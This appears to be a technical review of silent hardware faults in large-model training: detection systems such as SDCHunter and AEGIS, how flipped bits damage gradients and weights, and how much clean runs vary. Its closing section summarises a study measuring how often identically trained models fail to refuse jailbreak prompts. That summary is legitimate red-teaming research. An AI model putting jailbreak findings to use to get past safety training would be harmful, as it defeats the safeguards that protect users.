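### SDCHunter: replaying the exact workload

A loss spike from a faulty chip looks much like any other. In one case described by Zheng and colleagues, ByteDance's engineers ran training ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in at least six of the runs, not always at the same step, and stayed normal in at least two. A software bug would usually cause a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware, and they eventually confirmed that one GPU was defective.

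Unstable training can also produce spikes that appear in some replays but not others, because of the rounding differences described earlier. ByteDance removes this ambiguity by making its production runs deterministic, so healthy machines that repeat a step produce bit-identical results. Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.01% and a 70% cut in debugging time.

Their diagnostic system, SDCHunter, starts after an alarm such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash. It repeats the steps that triggered the alarm, with the same model, checkpoint and data, in two phases:

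1. SDCHunter divides the groups of GPUs that hold copies of the model into two halves and gives both halves the same data, so that every group has a partner that should produce identical results. It compares short fingerprints (hashes) of the numbers passing between sections of the model. If two partners disagree and there is no majority to settle it, a third set of healthy machines repeats the work. Operators then remove the faulty group and resume training.
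2. Away from the main run, SDCHunter repeats the bad step on the suspect group and on a healthy one. It compares every intermediate result, layer by layer, until it finds the first difference, and identifies the GPU that computed it. Engineers then replay the same work many times to confirm the fault.

The first phase replays fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes within an hour. The second phase takes less than another hour, while the manual process takes several days.

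The two phases are necessary because detailed checking is slow. Checking the output of every operation made training almost eight times as slow. It also lowered the error rate on two of the defective GPUs, probably because the extra work changed the timing that triggered the fault. Checking only the numbers that pass between sections adds less than 4% to training time.

Replaying the exact workload greatly improves the chance of triggering a fault, but the fault may still take many attempts to appear. Some GPUs gave a wrong result in every replay, while others did so in only one of 100 million. A test of any fixed length will miss some of the rarer faults.

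By July 2026, SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues report that it detected all of the confirmed cases, while standard stress tests found 20% to 30%. This comparison favours SDCHunter, because the confirmed cases appear to be the 40 GPUs it had found. In a fairer test, the researchers corrupted values on purpose, and SDCHunter detected 91% of those faults, after three steps on average.

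### AEGIS: checking calculations during training

SDCHunter starts only after an alarm, and most silent errors don't trigger one. Lei and colleagues built AEGIS to look for these errors while training continues. A quick check runs alongside the calculation and flags anything suspicious, then a slower check confirms or rejects each suspected error while the GPU is idle, waiting for other machines.

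One of the quick checks is a checksum on matrix products. Multiplying two matrices A and B and then adding up each row of the result should give the same totals as adding up each row of B first and multiplying A by those totals:

(AB)1 = A(B1)

Here 1 stands for a column of ones, so multiplying by it adds up each row. For example:

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
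- AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with totals of 41 and 93.
- The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these gives 41 and 93 again.

If the chip had computed 54 instead of 50, the second total would have been 97, and the mismatch would have exposed the error. The check takes little compute because multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices requires 4,096 times as many multiplications as multiplying one of them by a single column.

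Checksums work poorly with the 16-bit formats common in training, because rounding makes the two totals they compare differ even on a healthy chip. But GPUs add up each product in 32-bit precision and round it only at the end. AEGIS takes its totals before that rounding. In tests with deliberate errors, it detected almost all errors about as large as its normal rounding noise. Checksums on the rounded results needed errors to be roughly 10,000 times larger to detect them.

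For attention, AEGIS uses a different identity. The backward pass calculates

dV = PᵀdO

where dO is the gradient arriving at the attention layer, dV is the gradient for the values it combines, and P contains the shares of attention. Each row of P adds up to one, so the multiplication redistributes each row of dO without changing the overall total. The column totals of dV must therefore equal those of dO. An error in computing P usually breaks this rule too, so one comparison covers several operations.

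AEGIS also checks computations that training already does twice. To save memory, the software often discards intermediate results during the forward pass and recomputes them for the backward pass. AEGIS keeps a short fingerprint of the first result and compares it with the recomputed one, which matches exactly on a healthy chip.

A fingerprint mismatch is enough to confirm an error, but a checksum mismatch can also come from rounding. After a checksum mismatch, AEGIS therefore repeats a small part of the calculation and reports an error only if the result differs from the original by at least one bit. This check can miss a fault if the GPU gives the same wrong answer both times. Lei and colleagues observed only intermittent faults, but this may be partly because their method is better at finding them.

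During 35 million GPU-hours of production training, AEGIS confirmed 18 incidents and slowed training by 0.86%. It kept the slowdown this low by checking only a sample of the matrix products and attention calculations. Without sampling, the average slowdown was between 1.6% and 2.4%. Comparing recomputed results revealed 12 of the incidents, and checksums or related warnings revealed the other six. Thirteen incidents came in the first half of the period and five in the second, as engineers removed the faulty GPUs.

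Lei and colleagues investigated crashes and periodically replayed training jobs to look for errors that AEGIS had missed. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't cover. They acknowledge that others may have gone undetected.

AEGIS also gives a weaker warning when one GPU's checksum error is far larger than those of its peers. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Six came from one GPU whose suspected fault nobody could reproduce, and three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common. One confirmed mismatch was caused by a software bug that had overwritten memory.

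All the hardware faults that AEGIS confirmed were permanent, although they could go for long periods without causing errors. One GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, then failed again a month later with the same memory fault. Passing tests after a reboot is therefore weak evidence that a GPU is healthy.

ByteDance uses SDCHunter alongside other SDC detection tools, so the 40 GPUs in one study and the 13 in the other may overlap.

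### Comparing the ways of detection

The most thorough approach is to do every calculation twice and compare the results, which doubles the computation if done simply. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) limits the slowdown in two ways. Like AEGIS, it uses the recomputation that already happens in the backward pass as the second calculation. It also postpones much of the remaining duplicate work until the GPU is waiting for data from other machines. On up to 32 GPUs, SpareTrain slowed training by 3% to 14%. It has not yet been demonstrated on thousands of GPUs, where idle time may differ.

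Statistical alarms, at the other extreme, need almost no extra computation because they use numbers the run already produces, such as the loss and the size of the gradient. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with deliberate faults, an alarm on the loss detected 16% of the faults, after an average of 127 steps. An alarm on the gradient did about as well. An existing method that checks whether the optimizer state stays within mathematical limits detected 33%, after 25 steps. Altenbernd and colleagues propose a similar alarm that responds by recomputing the latest step.

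The detection rates in the next table come from Zheng and colleagues' tests on GPUs with real faults, except those for AEGIS and SpareTrain.

| Method | What it catches | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline stress tests | 20% to 38% of known faulty GPUs | Hours out of service | May never use the inputs that trigger the fault |
| Alarms on loss or gradient | 25% | Almost none | Late, and cannot identify the machine |
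| Limits on optimizer state | 50% | About 1% | Cannot identify the machine |
| Exact replay (SDCHunter) | All known faulty GPUs | Under 4%, plus the replay | Needs an alarm and deterministic training |
| Checksums and recomputation (AEGIS) | 8 of 8 in a small test | 0.86% with sampling | Covers only selected operations |
| Duplicate computation (SpareTrain) | Any error that differs between the two calculations | 3% to 14% | Higher cost |

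The share of faulty machines that offline tests find varies widely. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier ByteDance figure of about 70%, but in their own trial the vendor's diagnostics found only two of eight faulty machines. All eight had passed stress tests before entering the cluster, so the easily found faults had been filtered out. Offline tests are useful for initial screening, but a pass is weak evidence that a machine has no subtler faults.

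Repeating a calculation on the same GPU won't reveal a fault that always gives the same wrong answer, because the two results will match. SpareTrain and AEGIS's comparison of recomputed results both have this weakness. SDCHunter avoids it by comparing different machines. As Vavelidou and colleagues argue, though, factory tests are more likely to catch consistent errors, so comparisons on a single chip should still find many of the faults that reach a data centre.

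The evidence favours combining methods. AEGIS adds little enough overhead to run all the time, and it finds errors that never visibly affect the loss. SDCHunter is better suited to tracing the fault after an alarm from anywhere in the model. In the trial on eight machines, no single AEGIS check found every fault, so even one detection system needs several kinds of check.

### What an operator knows after an alarm

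After an alarm, an operator needs to know which machine is faulty, when it began making errors and which checkpoints it may have corrupted. The operator can't learn any of this from an alarm on the loss, because every copy of the model has already applied the faulty gradient.

Finding the faulty machine is urgent because a large cluster doesn't have enough spare machines to replace every suspect one, as *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) points out. AEGIS identifies the GPU when it confirms an error, while SDCHunter first narrows the search to a group. Without such tools, the search can take much longer. Salpekar and colleagues' investigations took several hours to several days. They traced the 32 damaged weights to a machine by looking up which server had held that part of the model. They also built a tool that runs the same short training job on many servers and looks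 for any whose checkpoint differs from the rest.

The date the errors began is harder to establish. The alarm gives only the latest possible date. A faulty GPU can pass many tests, so the errors may have begun before the machine's last successful test. AEGIS checks only a sample of some operations, so a GPU may have made errors before AEGIS first reported one.

If operators don't know when a fault began, they don't know which checkpoints it damaged. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, a GPU corrupts the weights at step 9,990, and the loss alarm goes off at step 10,117. The latest checkpoint, at step 10,000, already contains the damage. If training is deterministic, the operator can check that checkpoint by replaying from step 9,750 on healthy machines. Something went wrong in those 250 steps if the replay doesn't match the saved checkpoint. A match shows that the steps were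 correct, but doesn't rule out errors before step 9,750.

When a fault rarely has a visible effect on the loss, it can corrupt more checkpoints before anyone notices. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault with a 0.01% chance per step of visibly changing the loss will go unnoticed for about 10,000 steps and may corrupt at least ten checkpoints. Finding the faulty GPU by ordinary replay would then take nearly three times as much computation as the whole training run.

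An operator who has deleted most older checkpoints may have no clean one to return to. Even with the checkpoints, tracing the damage requires a record of which machine did which work at each step. If the faulty machine previously worked on other models, their checkpoints are suspect too.

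## What silent faults do to a model in training

A faulty chip may produce only one wrong number among the billions computed in a training step. The effect on the model depends on how large the error is, where in the step it occurs, and how stable training was beforehand.

### How far one flipped bit moves a number

Many silent faults flip bits, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The bfloat16 format stores a number as one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Its value is normally

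±(1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 127)

where E is the whole number that the exponent bits spell out in binary. If we count those bits from 0 at the low end, changing bit j from 0 to 1 adds 2^j to E, which multiplies the value by 2^(2^j):

| Exponent bit | Factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 |
| 4 | 65,536 |
| 5 | About 4.3 billion |
| 6 | About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 7 | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

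Changing a bit from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. For a gradient of about 0.001, E is 117, or 01110101 in binary. Bit 3 is 0, and flipping it turns 0.001 into 0.256. Bit 4 is 1, and flipping it leaves about 0.000000015, which is effectively zero. Bit 7 is 0 for every number smaller than 2, as nearly all gradients are, so flipping it usually produces an enormous value. A flip in the fraction never changes a number by more than half its value.

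Altenbernd and colleagues used fault injection to test each bit position, deliberately flipping bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training a 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps. Flipping exponent bit 3 or 4 raised the final loss, and flipping exponent bit 5, 6 or 7 produced NaN values. Flipping the lower exponent bits, the fraction bits or the sign bit made no measurable difference.

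A real defect can corrupt many numbers at once. *LLM-PRISM* simulated permanent faults in the circuits of NVIDIA's H100 GPU. One fault in a matrix unit corrupted small square patches of the result, and one in a cache corrupted an entire row.

### From a wrong number to a wrong update

A silent fault in the forward pass corrupts an activation, an intermediate value that later layers use. Normalisation layers and softmax limit the effect of very large values. The model may predict some tokens badly, but the software discards the activation after that step. A fault in the backward pass corrupts part of a gradient, which directly affects the weights.

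Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults separately into five matrix operations in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass. Forward faults occasionally caused small loss spikes that disappeared immediately, and in one operation they drove attention logits as high as 3 × 10²⁰. Almost all measurable increases in the final loss came from backward faults. The overall size of the gradient, normally about 2, rose to between 100 and 10¹⁹ in some of those runs and to infinity in others.

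A cluster then averages the wrong gradient with those from the other copies of the model. Suppose one of 16 copies computes 0.256 and the rest compute the correct value, 0.001. The average is about 0.017, or 17 times the correct value. With 1,000 copies, it is only 26% too large. A large cluster therefore makes modest errors much smaller, but an error in the billions would still distort the average badly, and an infinite value would make the average infinite.

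The software then clips the gradient: if its overall size exceeds a cap, the software multiplies every value in it by the cap divided by that size. With a cap of 1.0, a single wrong value of 1,000 causes clipping to shrink all the correct values a thousandfold, so the clipped gradient consists almost entirely of the error.

Even larger errors make clipping set the whole gradient to zero. Clipping multiplies the gradient by the cap divided by the gradient's size. Computing that size involves squaring every value, and in 32-bit arithmetic the result overflows to infinity once any value passes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so the multiplier becomes zero. Altenbernd and colleagues saw this happen on one GPU and point out that in a cluster it would waste every machine's work for that step. Adam would still update the weights, using only its average of past gradients.

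One bad gradient can affect Adam for a long time. Suppose a weight's gradients are usually about 0.0001 and it receives a wrong gradient that is 1 after clipping, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The weight immediately moves by about three times the learning rate, and by about 32 times in total as the average of past gradients fades. The average of squared gradients jumps to 0.001 and takes about 11,500 steps to return to its usual 10⁻⁸. After the initial large moves, the weight's updates are unusually small until that average recovers. With β₂ = 0.95, recovery takes about 300 steps.

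Without clipping, the damage can be permanent. In one run by Altenbernd and colleagues, a huge gradient made the average of squared gradients infinite, which reduced the affected weights' updates to zero and stalled training.

### Training on real faulty machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied real faults instead of simulated ones. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its stress tests and 15 that had passed. Training was deterministic, so any difference in results between a faulty machine and a healthy one came from the hardware.

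They ran each faulty machine alongside a healthy one and compared the two at three levels. At the two finer levels, they kept replacing the faulty machine's values with correct ones so that errors could not build up.

| Level | What they corrected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One block of the network | The output of every attention and feed-forward block | No errors on three machines; 2.9% of values wrong in one type of block on the worst |
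| One training step | The weights, after every update | Gradient error at most 5.1% of the gradient's size |
| A training run | Nothing | Nearly identical loss, but weights that drifted apart |

Some wrong values were trillions of times too large, but the gradient could still be nearly right. Few values were wrong, and when the correct value is close to zero, even a small error can make the result many times too large. The errors came in bursts. In the uncorrected run, one machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights quickly began to drift.

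That run trained a model with about 8 billion parameters for 2,500 steps. On most machines the weights drifted from the healthy copy at similar speeds, even though some machines made errors far more often than others. This supports Ma and colleagues' conclusion that a fault only starts the drift, and that the shape of the loss then increases it.

They also conclude that faulty machines lead models to "different optima". This is harder to accept because the runs covered only 2.5% of a planned 100,000-step schedule, so the models had not yet reached any optimum. A harmless rounding difference would probably have made the weights drift too, but the pre-training experiment did not test this.

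In their fine-tuning experiment, they trained Mistral 7B, an open model, on six question-answering tests, once on each faulty machine and, for comparison, twice on a healthy one with the data in different orders. On CosmosQA, a reading test, the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%, and the models from 14 of the 15 faulty machines scored within about one point of that. At most 6.2% of those models' answers differed from the healthy model's, compared with 6.7% when the data was reordered. On ScienceQA, however, six faulty machines changed more answers than reordering did, up to 21.5% compared with 14.6%. With only one reordered run per test, we can't tell whether this is more than healthy runs normally vary.

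The remaining machine produced a CosmosQA model that scored zero. The loss spiked on three machines during training for that test and recovered on two of them, but on this one the spike came near the end of training. Guessing among the four answers would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The same machine also produced a model that scored zero on RACE, another reading test, but its models for the other four tests were normal.

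### When the same fault does more damage

In a follow-up study, Amazon researchers used 12 faulty machines to examine which training conditions make faults worse. They trained a 24-layer model for 5,000 steps on each machine and counted a machine as worse if its final loss was more than 0.5% above a healthy machine's.

| Learning rate | β₂ | Worst final loss, compared with a healthy machine | Machines that did worse |
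|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | +0.17% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | +0.32% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | One machine diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | +0.27% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | +3.08% | 6 |

Faults did the most damage at the settings where the healthy machine's loss also spiked more. Each comparison used a single healthy run, and an unstable run may end differently after any small change, so chance could explain some of the extra loss.

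The damage also depends on when the faults begin. With a learning rate of 0.005, machines that started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, after the warm-up, ended at most 0.05% worse. But at another setting, five machines did worse even though they started from a healthy checkpoint at step 3,000 and the healthy run was stable from then on. *LLM-PRISM* also reports more damage from faults that begin earlier in training.

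The Amazon researchers also tried two wider models. On one machine, the original model trained without errors and a wider one trained almost normally, but the widest developed huge gradients and then NaN values. Skipping the NaN steps did not fix the problem. Larger matrices may use the faulty circuit more heavily or push numbers closer to their limits. This happened on only one machine, but it shows that a test with a small model can miss a fault that would ruin a larger model's training.

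How often a fault occurs has a strong effect too. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into one sensitive operation at four rates. A clean run ended with a loss of 4.30, varying by about 0.006 between seeds:

| Steps with a fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |

*LLM-PRISM* covers many more kinds of fault, in 7,664 training runs on 16 GPUs, with a permanent defect simulated in one GPU. The models were two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The team measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. Faults had no detectable effect on perplexity when they affected up to 1% of steps, but began to worsen it at 5%.

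Clean runs varied by up to 1% around a perplexity of 28.5, so the team treated a difference within 1% as no change. Between 57% and 76% of the runs with faults met that standard, depending on the model and number format. The smaller model gave these results:

| Number format | Unchanged | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
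| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The team ranks FP8 as the most resilient format because its surviving runs were nearly normal, even though FP8 runs also crashed most often. That ranking makes sense for a developer who mainly fears hidden damage, since a crash is noticeable. The team says lower-precision formats crash more because their range is narrower, but this does not work for bfloat16, which has a much wider range than fp16. A better explanation may be that a flipped bit can multiply a bfloat16 number by up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ but an fp16 number by at most 65,536.

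### Damage that the loss does not show

Some of the *LLM-PRISM* runs had obvious loss spikes, then either recovered or kept getting worse. Others settled at a slightly higher loss without warning. In the least visible cases, the loss looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the clean run.

The team then tested versions of the larger GPT-2 model on filling in missing words and working out what pronouns refer to. Models whose loss had recovered from a spike, or had never looked abnormal, still scored below the clean models. This is the most direct evidence that a fault can reduce a model's abilities without a lasting effect on the loss. But the 1% yardstick applies to perplexity, so it is unclear whether the drops on these tests exceed the normal variation between clean runs.

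Studies differ on where faults do the most damage. In LLM-PRISM, errors in weight gradients did little harm, while errors in forward outputs and in the gradients passed back between layers did much more. But Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass fairly robust. The faults in their study affected a few multiplications on a single GPU, whereas those in LLM-PRISM could corrupt whole patches or rows.

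LLM-PRISM suggests that averaging across GPUs dilutes errors in weight gradients but not errors in forward outputs or in gradients passed back to earlier layers. This can't be the full explanation, because everything the faulty GPU contributes to an update goes through the same average. Those other errors also spread to many other gradients before the averaging, which may matter more.

*TrainSDC* examines the forward pass more closely. Its researchers trained two models, with 135 million and 124 million parameters, and corrupted the output of one component at a time in 1% of steps. They recorded the largest amount by which the loss exceeded that of a clean run, and the difference that remained at the end of training.

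Faults in the feed-forward layers, or in the value vectors that attention combines, caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded. Faults in the attention queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest final differences. Softmax limits the immediate effect of a wrong query or key, but the model still attends to the wrong tokens, which changes its later weight updates. The pattern also held in a different layer, at a lower fault rate and with a different number of corrupted values. An alarm based on the loss would tend to miss the forward-pass faults with the most lasting effects.

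Altenbernd and colleagues may have missed such effects because they corrupted fewer values and used a less sensitive comparison. For one of TrainSDC's models, the final losses of clean runs differed by at most 0.00046, less than a tenth of the variation between Altenbernd and colleagues' seeds. An effect can be large compared with 0.00046 and still be small in absolute terms.

A further test trained a model with the Llama 3.2-1B architecture, which has about a billion parameters, from random weights. Each injection corrupted ten values in either the forward or the backward pass. The final perplexity was 4.04 points higher than in the clean run, and the two models agreed on the most likely next token 94.2% of the time. With 100,000 corrupted values per injection, training diverged.

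The 4.04-point increase in perplexity amounts to less than 2%. The model had seen only about 100 million tokens, and the reported difference in loss implies that its perplexity without the faults was about 230.

The test also injected a fault at almost every step, 813 times between steps 1,222 and 2,035, far above the rate in real clusters. At ByteDance's rate of confirmed incidents, the six GPUs in this test would have one incident about every 36 years. A GPU that is already defective can fail much more often, so the test is closer to training on one of the worst known chips than to ordinary training.

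### Detecting and undoing the damage

If a system detects a bad step quickly, it can repeat the step before the damage spreads. Altenbernd and colleagues monitor the size of Adam's weight updates. They repeat the latest step when that size changes suddenly, especially if the gradient also jumps.

They tested this over 10,000 steps with a fault about every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps:

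| Model size | Clean loss | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without recomputation, the faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. Monitoring slowed training by about 1%. The result is encouraging but somewhat optimistic, because the researchers switched the fault off during each recomputation, whereas a real defective GPU might produce the same error again. They also chose the operations where faults did the most damage, which probably made the faults easier to detect.

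*TrainSDC* combines three protections:

- It computes every query and key twice and compares short fingerprints of the results.
- It checks whether the values passing through a layer grow much more on one machine than on the others.
- It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same number afterwards.

Scaling a gradient changes which of its exponent bits are 0. A gradient of 2⁻¹⁸ has an exponent field E of 109, or 01101101 in binary, so flipping bit 4 multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, E is 124, or 01111100, and flipping the same bit makes the number smaller. Scaling cannot prevent the largest errors, which come from flipping bit 7, because that bit is still 0.

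With all three protections, the Llama model's perplexity stayed within 0.01 of the clean run with ten corrupted values per injection, and rose by only 0.17 with 100,000. The protections slowed training by 1.65% for this model and 6.76% for a second one.

Tests of each protection alone don't fully support the emphasis on queries and keys. With ten corrupted values, checking only the queries and keys reduced the perplexity increase from 4.04 to 4.00, while scaling the gradients alone reduced it to 0.07. Most of the damage therefore came from the backward pass, as in Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments. The forward checks missed more than half of these small forward faults, but the final model was almost normal, so most of the missed faults were probably harmless. With 100,000 corrupted values, no single protection was enough.

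The Amazon follow-up tested limiting each gradient relative to its recent history. This prevented divergence and narrowed the gap between faulty and healthy machines, but it did not prevent the NaN values in the widest model, and some limits slightly worsened training on healthy machines.

### Real faults and injected faults

The studies differ in how they obtained faults and how much they trained:

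| Study | Source of faults | Largest model | Training length | Hardware per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 15 faulty machines | About 8 billion parameters | 2,500 steps, plus fine-tuning | One machine |
| Amazon follow-up | 12 faulty machines | Roughly 5 billion (estimated from its dimensions) | Up to 6,000 steps | One machine |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Flipped bits in matrix multiplications | 1.3 billion | Up to 10,000 steps | One GPU |
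| *LLM-PRISM* | Error patterns from simulated circuits | 355 million | Complete runs on a small dataset | 16 GPUs |
| *TrainSDC* | Flipped bits in layer outputs and gradients | About 1 billion | 2,035 steps | Six GPUs in the main test |

Real machines produce realistic errors, but researchers can't choose when or where the errors occur. Measuring the errors can also change them, as it did at ByteDance. One of Ma and colleagues' machines computed a wrong gradient at every step when the researchers compared it once per step, but rarely made an error when they compared it after every block.

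Injecting errors gives researchers control, but the results depend on which errors they choose. Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted only matrix multiplications. Zheng and colleagues found that the matrix units in ByteDance's defective GPUs failed less often than the units for more complex mathematical functions. Faults in those units might affect training differently.

Researchers have studied silent faults by selecting machines already known to be faulty or by injecting errors at high rates. Both kinds of study suggest that many faults leave the final loss close to normal, that weights can drift without an obvious warning, and that a few faults ruin a model. Because of how the machines and error rates were chosen, these studies don't show how often each outcome occurs on real clusters.

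In production, averaging does not always protect a large run. Lei and colleagues describe a fault in a job on about 10,000 GPUs that caused clear spikes in the loss and the gradient. The spikes disappeared after engineers removed the faulty GPU and resumed training. The engineers had no reason to finish training with it still in the job, so we don't know what model that would have produced.

None of these studies compares finished models at the scale of current large runs. Ma and colleagues' pre-training test used about 2.6 billion tokens, roughly one six-thousandth of the number used to pre-train the largest K2-Horizon model. In a longer run, a model has more time to recover from a fault, but a defective chip also has more time to make errors.

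The studies also measure very little of the models' behaviour. They report loss, perplexity, scores on a few language tests, and how often two models choose the same answer or token. None tests whether a fault changes which requests a model refuses, how honestly it answers, or how it acts as an agent. In the TrainSDC test, the two models' most likely next tokens differed 5.8% of the time, but that figure doesn't distinguish harmless synonyms from changed answers.

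## Whether these events change what a model learns

An unplanned change can affect a model's weights, its loss, its benchmark scores or its behaviour, such as which requests it refuses. These don't always change together. On faulty machines, for example, weights drifted while the loss stayed nearly normal.

To tell whether an event mattered, we would have to compare the finished model with the one the same run would have produced without the event. Two runs of the same recipe usually differ a little even when neither has such an event, so an event matters if it changes the model by more than that.

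### How large clean-run variation is

*TrainSDC* divides each faulty run's deviation by the largest gap between the final losses of any two clean runs. That gap was 0.000456 for a model called SmolLM2 and 0.000389 for a second model. A fault that raised SmolLM2's final loss by 0.002 would score about 4.4. A score above 1 means the deviation is larger than any difference between the clean runs.

The threshold for an unusual loss difference has to be higher partway through training than at the end. At the same step, the losses of two clean SmolLM2 runs differed by as much as 0.0093, about 20 times the largest final gap. Adding more clean runs can widen the largest gap but not narrow it, so a threshold based on a few runs may be too low.

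These runs covered only 813 steps and differed only through effects such as rounding. Complete runs with different seeds vary much more. *rig training logs*, published by a developer known as honglu2875, contains records of 342 small runs, including 63 that changed only the seed, which sets both the starting weights and the data order. Other runs kept the same seed and data but used a different number and type of chips, so any difference came from rounding.

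| What differed | Model size | Difference in final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, over 813 steps | 135 million | At most 0.0005 |
| Number and type of chips | Not given | 0.004 to 0.023 |
| Seed | 125 million | Standard deviation of 0.0055 |
| Seed | 60 million | Standard deviation of 0.0167 |

Whether a fault's effect looks large can depend on the yardstick. Suppose a fault raises the final loss by 0.005. That is 11 times the rounding variation TrainSDC uses as its yardstick, but less than a third of the standard deviation between seeds at 60 million parameters. This comparison is rough because the models and training lengths differ. Rounding variation is the right yardstick for asking whether a fault changed a particular run, while the spread between seeds is better for asking whether the resulting model is unusual for its recipe.

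### Similar scores, different answers

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs with different seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Benchmark accuracy varied little between seeds at every size, except in two runs that had loss spikes.

The individual answers were much less consistent. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of four-option questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of them. Two models can therefore have nearly the same score and still disagree on more than a third of the questions.

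*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five of these runs. The runs became more alike in the first 256 steps, as they learned how common each token is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, even though all were improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest never did.

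The remaining differences were greatest for rare tokens and for nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the trained models differed more from one another than they had before training. This mostly doesn't show in the average loss because rare tokens contribute little to it. One of the five 410-million-parameter runs was one of the two with loss spikes, so a little of the difference at that size may not be variation between clean runs.

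The evidence on social bias is hard to interpret. Van der Wal and colleagues found that gender-bias scores varied widely between seeds, but they attribute this to small, unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models.

### Why the timing of a disturbance matters

A tiny disturbance seems to matter most at the very beginning of training. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues copied partly trained networks and trained the copies on differently ordered data. They then checked whether the copies had ended up in the same low region of the loss. The test blends the two sets of weights, θ and θ′, in every proportion α between 0 and 1 and looks for a rise in the loss, ℓ:

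barrier = the largest value of ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and their midpoint has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is at least 1.4. When there is almost no barrier, researchers call the networks linearly mode-connected. Frankle and colleagues found that copies made after an early unstable period were usually connected in this way.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a single disturbance by removing all other randomness. They copied a network, changed one copy slightly and trained both on identical data. In a small image classifier, changing one weight at the start produced a large barrier. The same change had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through training, only a disturbance about a tenth as large as the network's starting weights left any barrier. *New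 Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that very small disturbances cause lasting differences only if they come early.

If large language models behave the same way, a restart halfway through a run would usually leave the model in the same region. However, Kwok and colleagues found that the Adam optimizer and weight decay, which most language models use, made training more sensitive. In some language models, longer pre-training also made later fine-tuning more sensitive, so small differences might grow again at that stage. Even networks with no barrier between them can give different answers to individual examples.

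### Refusal in repeated runs

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on behaviour. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The team took one-billion-parameter models from 25 data recipes, with three pre-training seeds for each recipe, and gave two copies of each model the same safety training with the examples in different orders. Each of the resulting 150 models answered about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. The team measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt and correlated these rates between models.

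To isolate the effect of tiny differences, the team also repeated one pre-training run twice on its own hardware, using the original seed. The starting weights and data order were the same, so only the hardware, software and rounding could differ.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The whole pre-training run | 0.984 |
| Data and seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| Data only | 0.811 |
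| Neither data nor run | 0.779 |

Repeated runs from the same seed produced models that differed almost as much as models from different seeds. This strongly suggests that trivial differences can change which prompts a model refuses, at least when they are present from the first step. A restart partway through should matter less if sensitivity falls during training, but nobody seems to have tested this.

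The data mattered more for how often models failed to refuse. It accounted for 49% of the variation in the average rate, compared with 32% for the pre-training run and 19% for the safety-training seed, though these estimates are imprecise. A single model's average typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points.

The automated judge often missed refusals. It estimated an average non-refusal rate of 53%, while a check against human labels suggested 28%. But human labels for four of the models showed the same pattern as the judge's labels. It is less certain that the results apply to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, whose predictions may vary less between runs.

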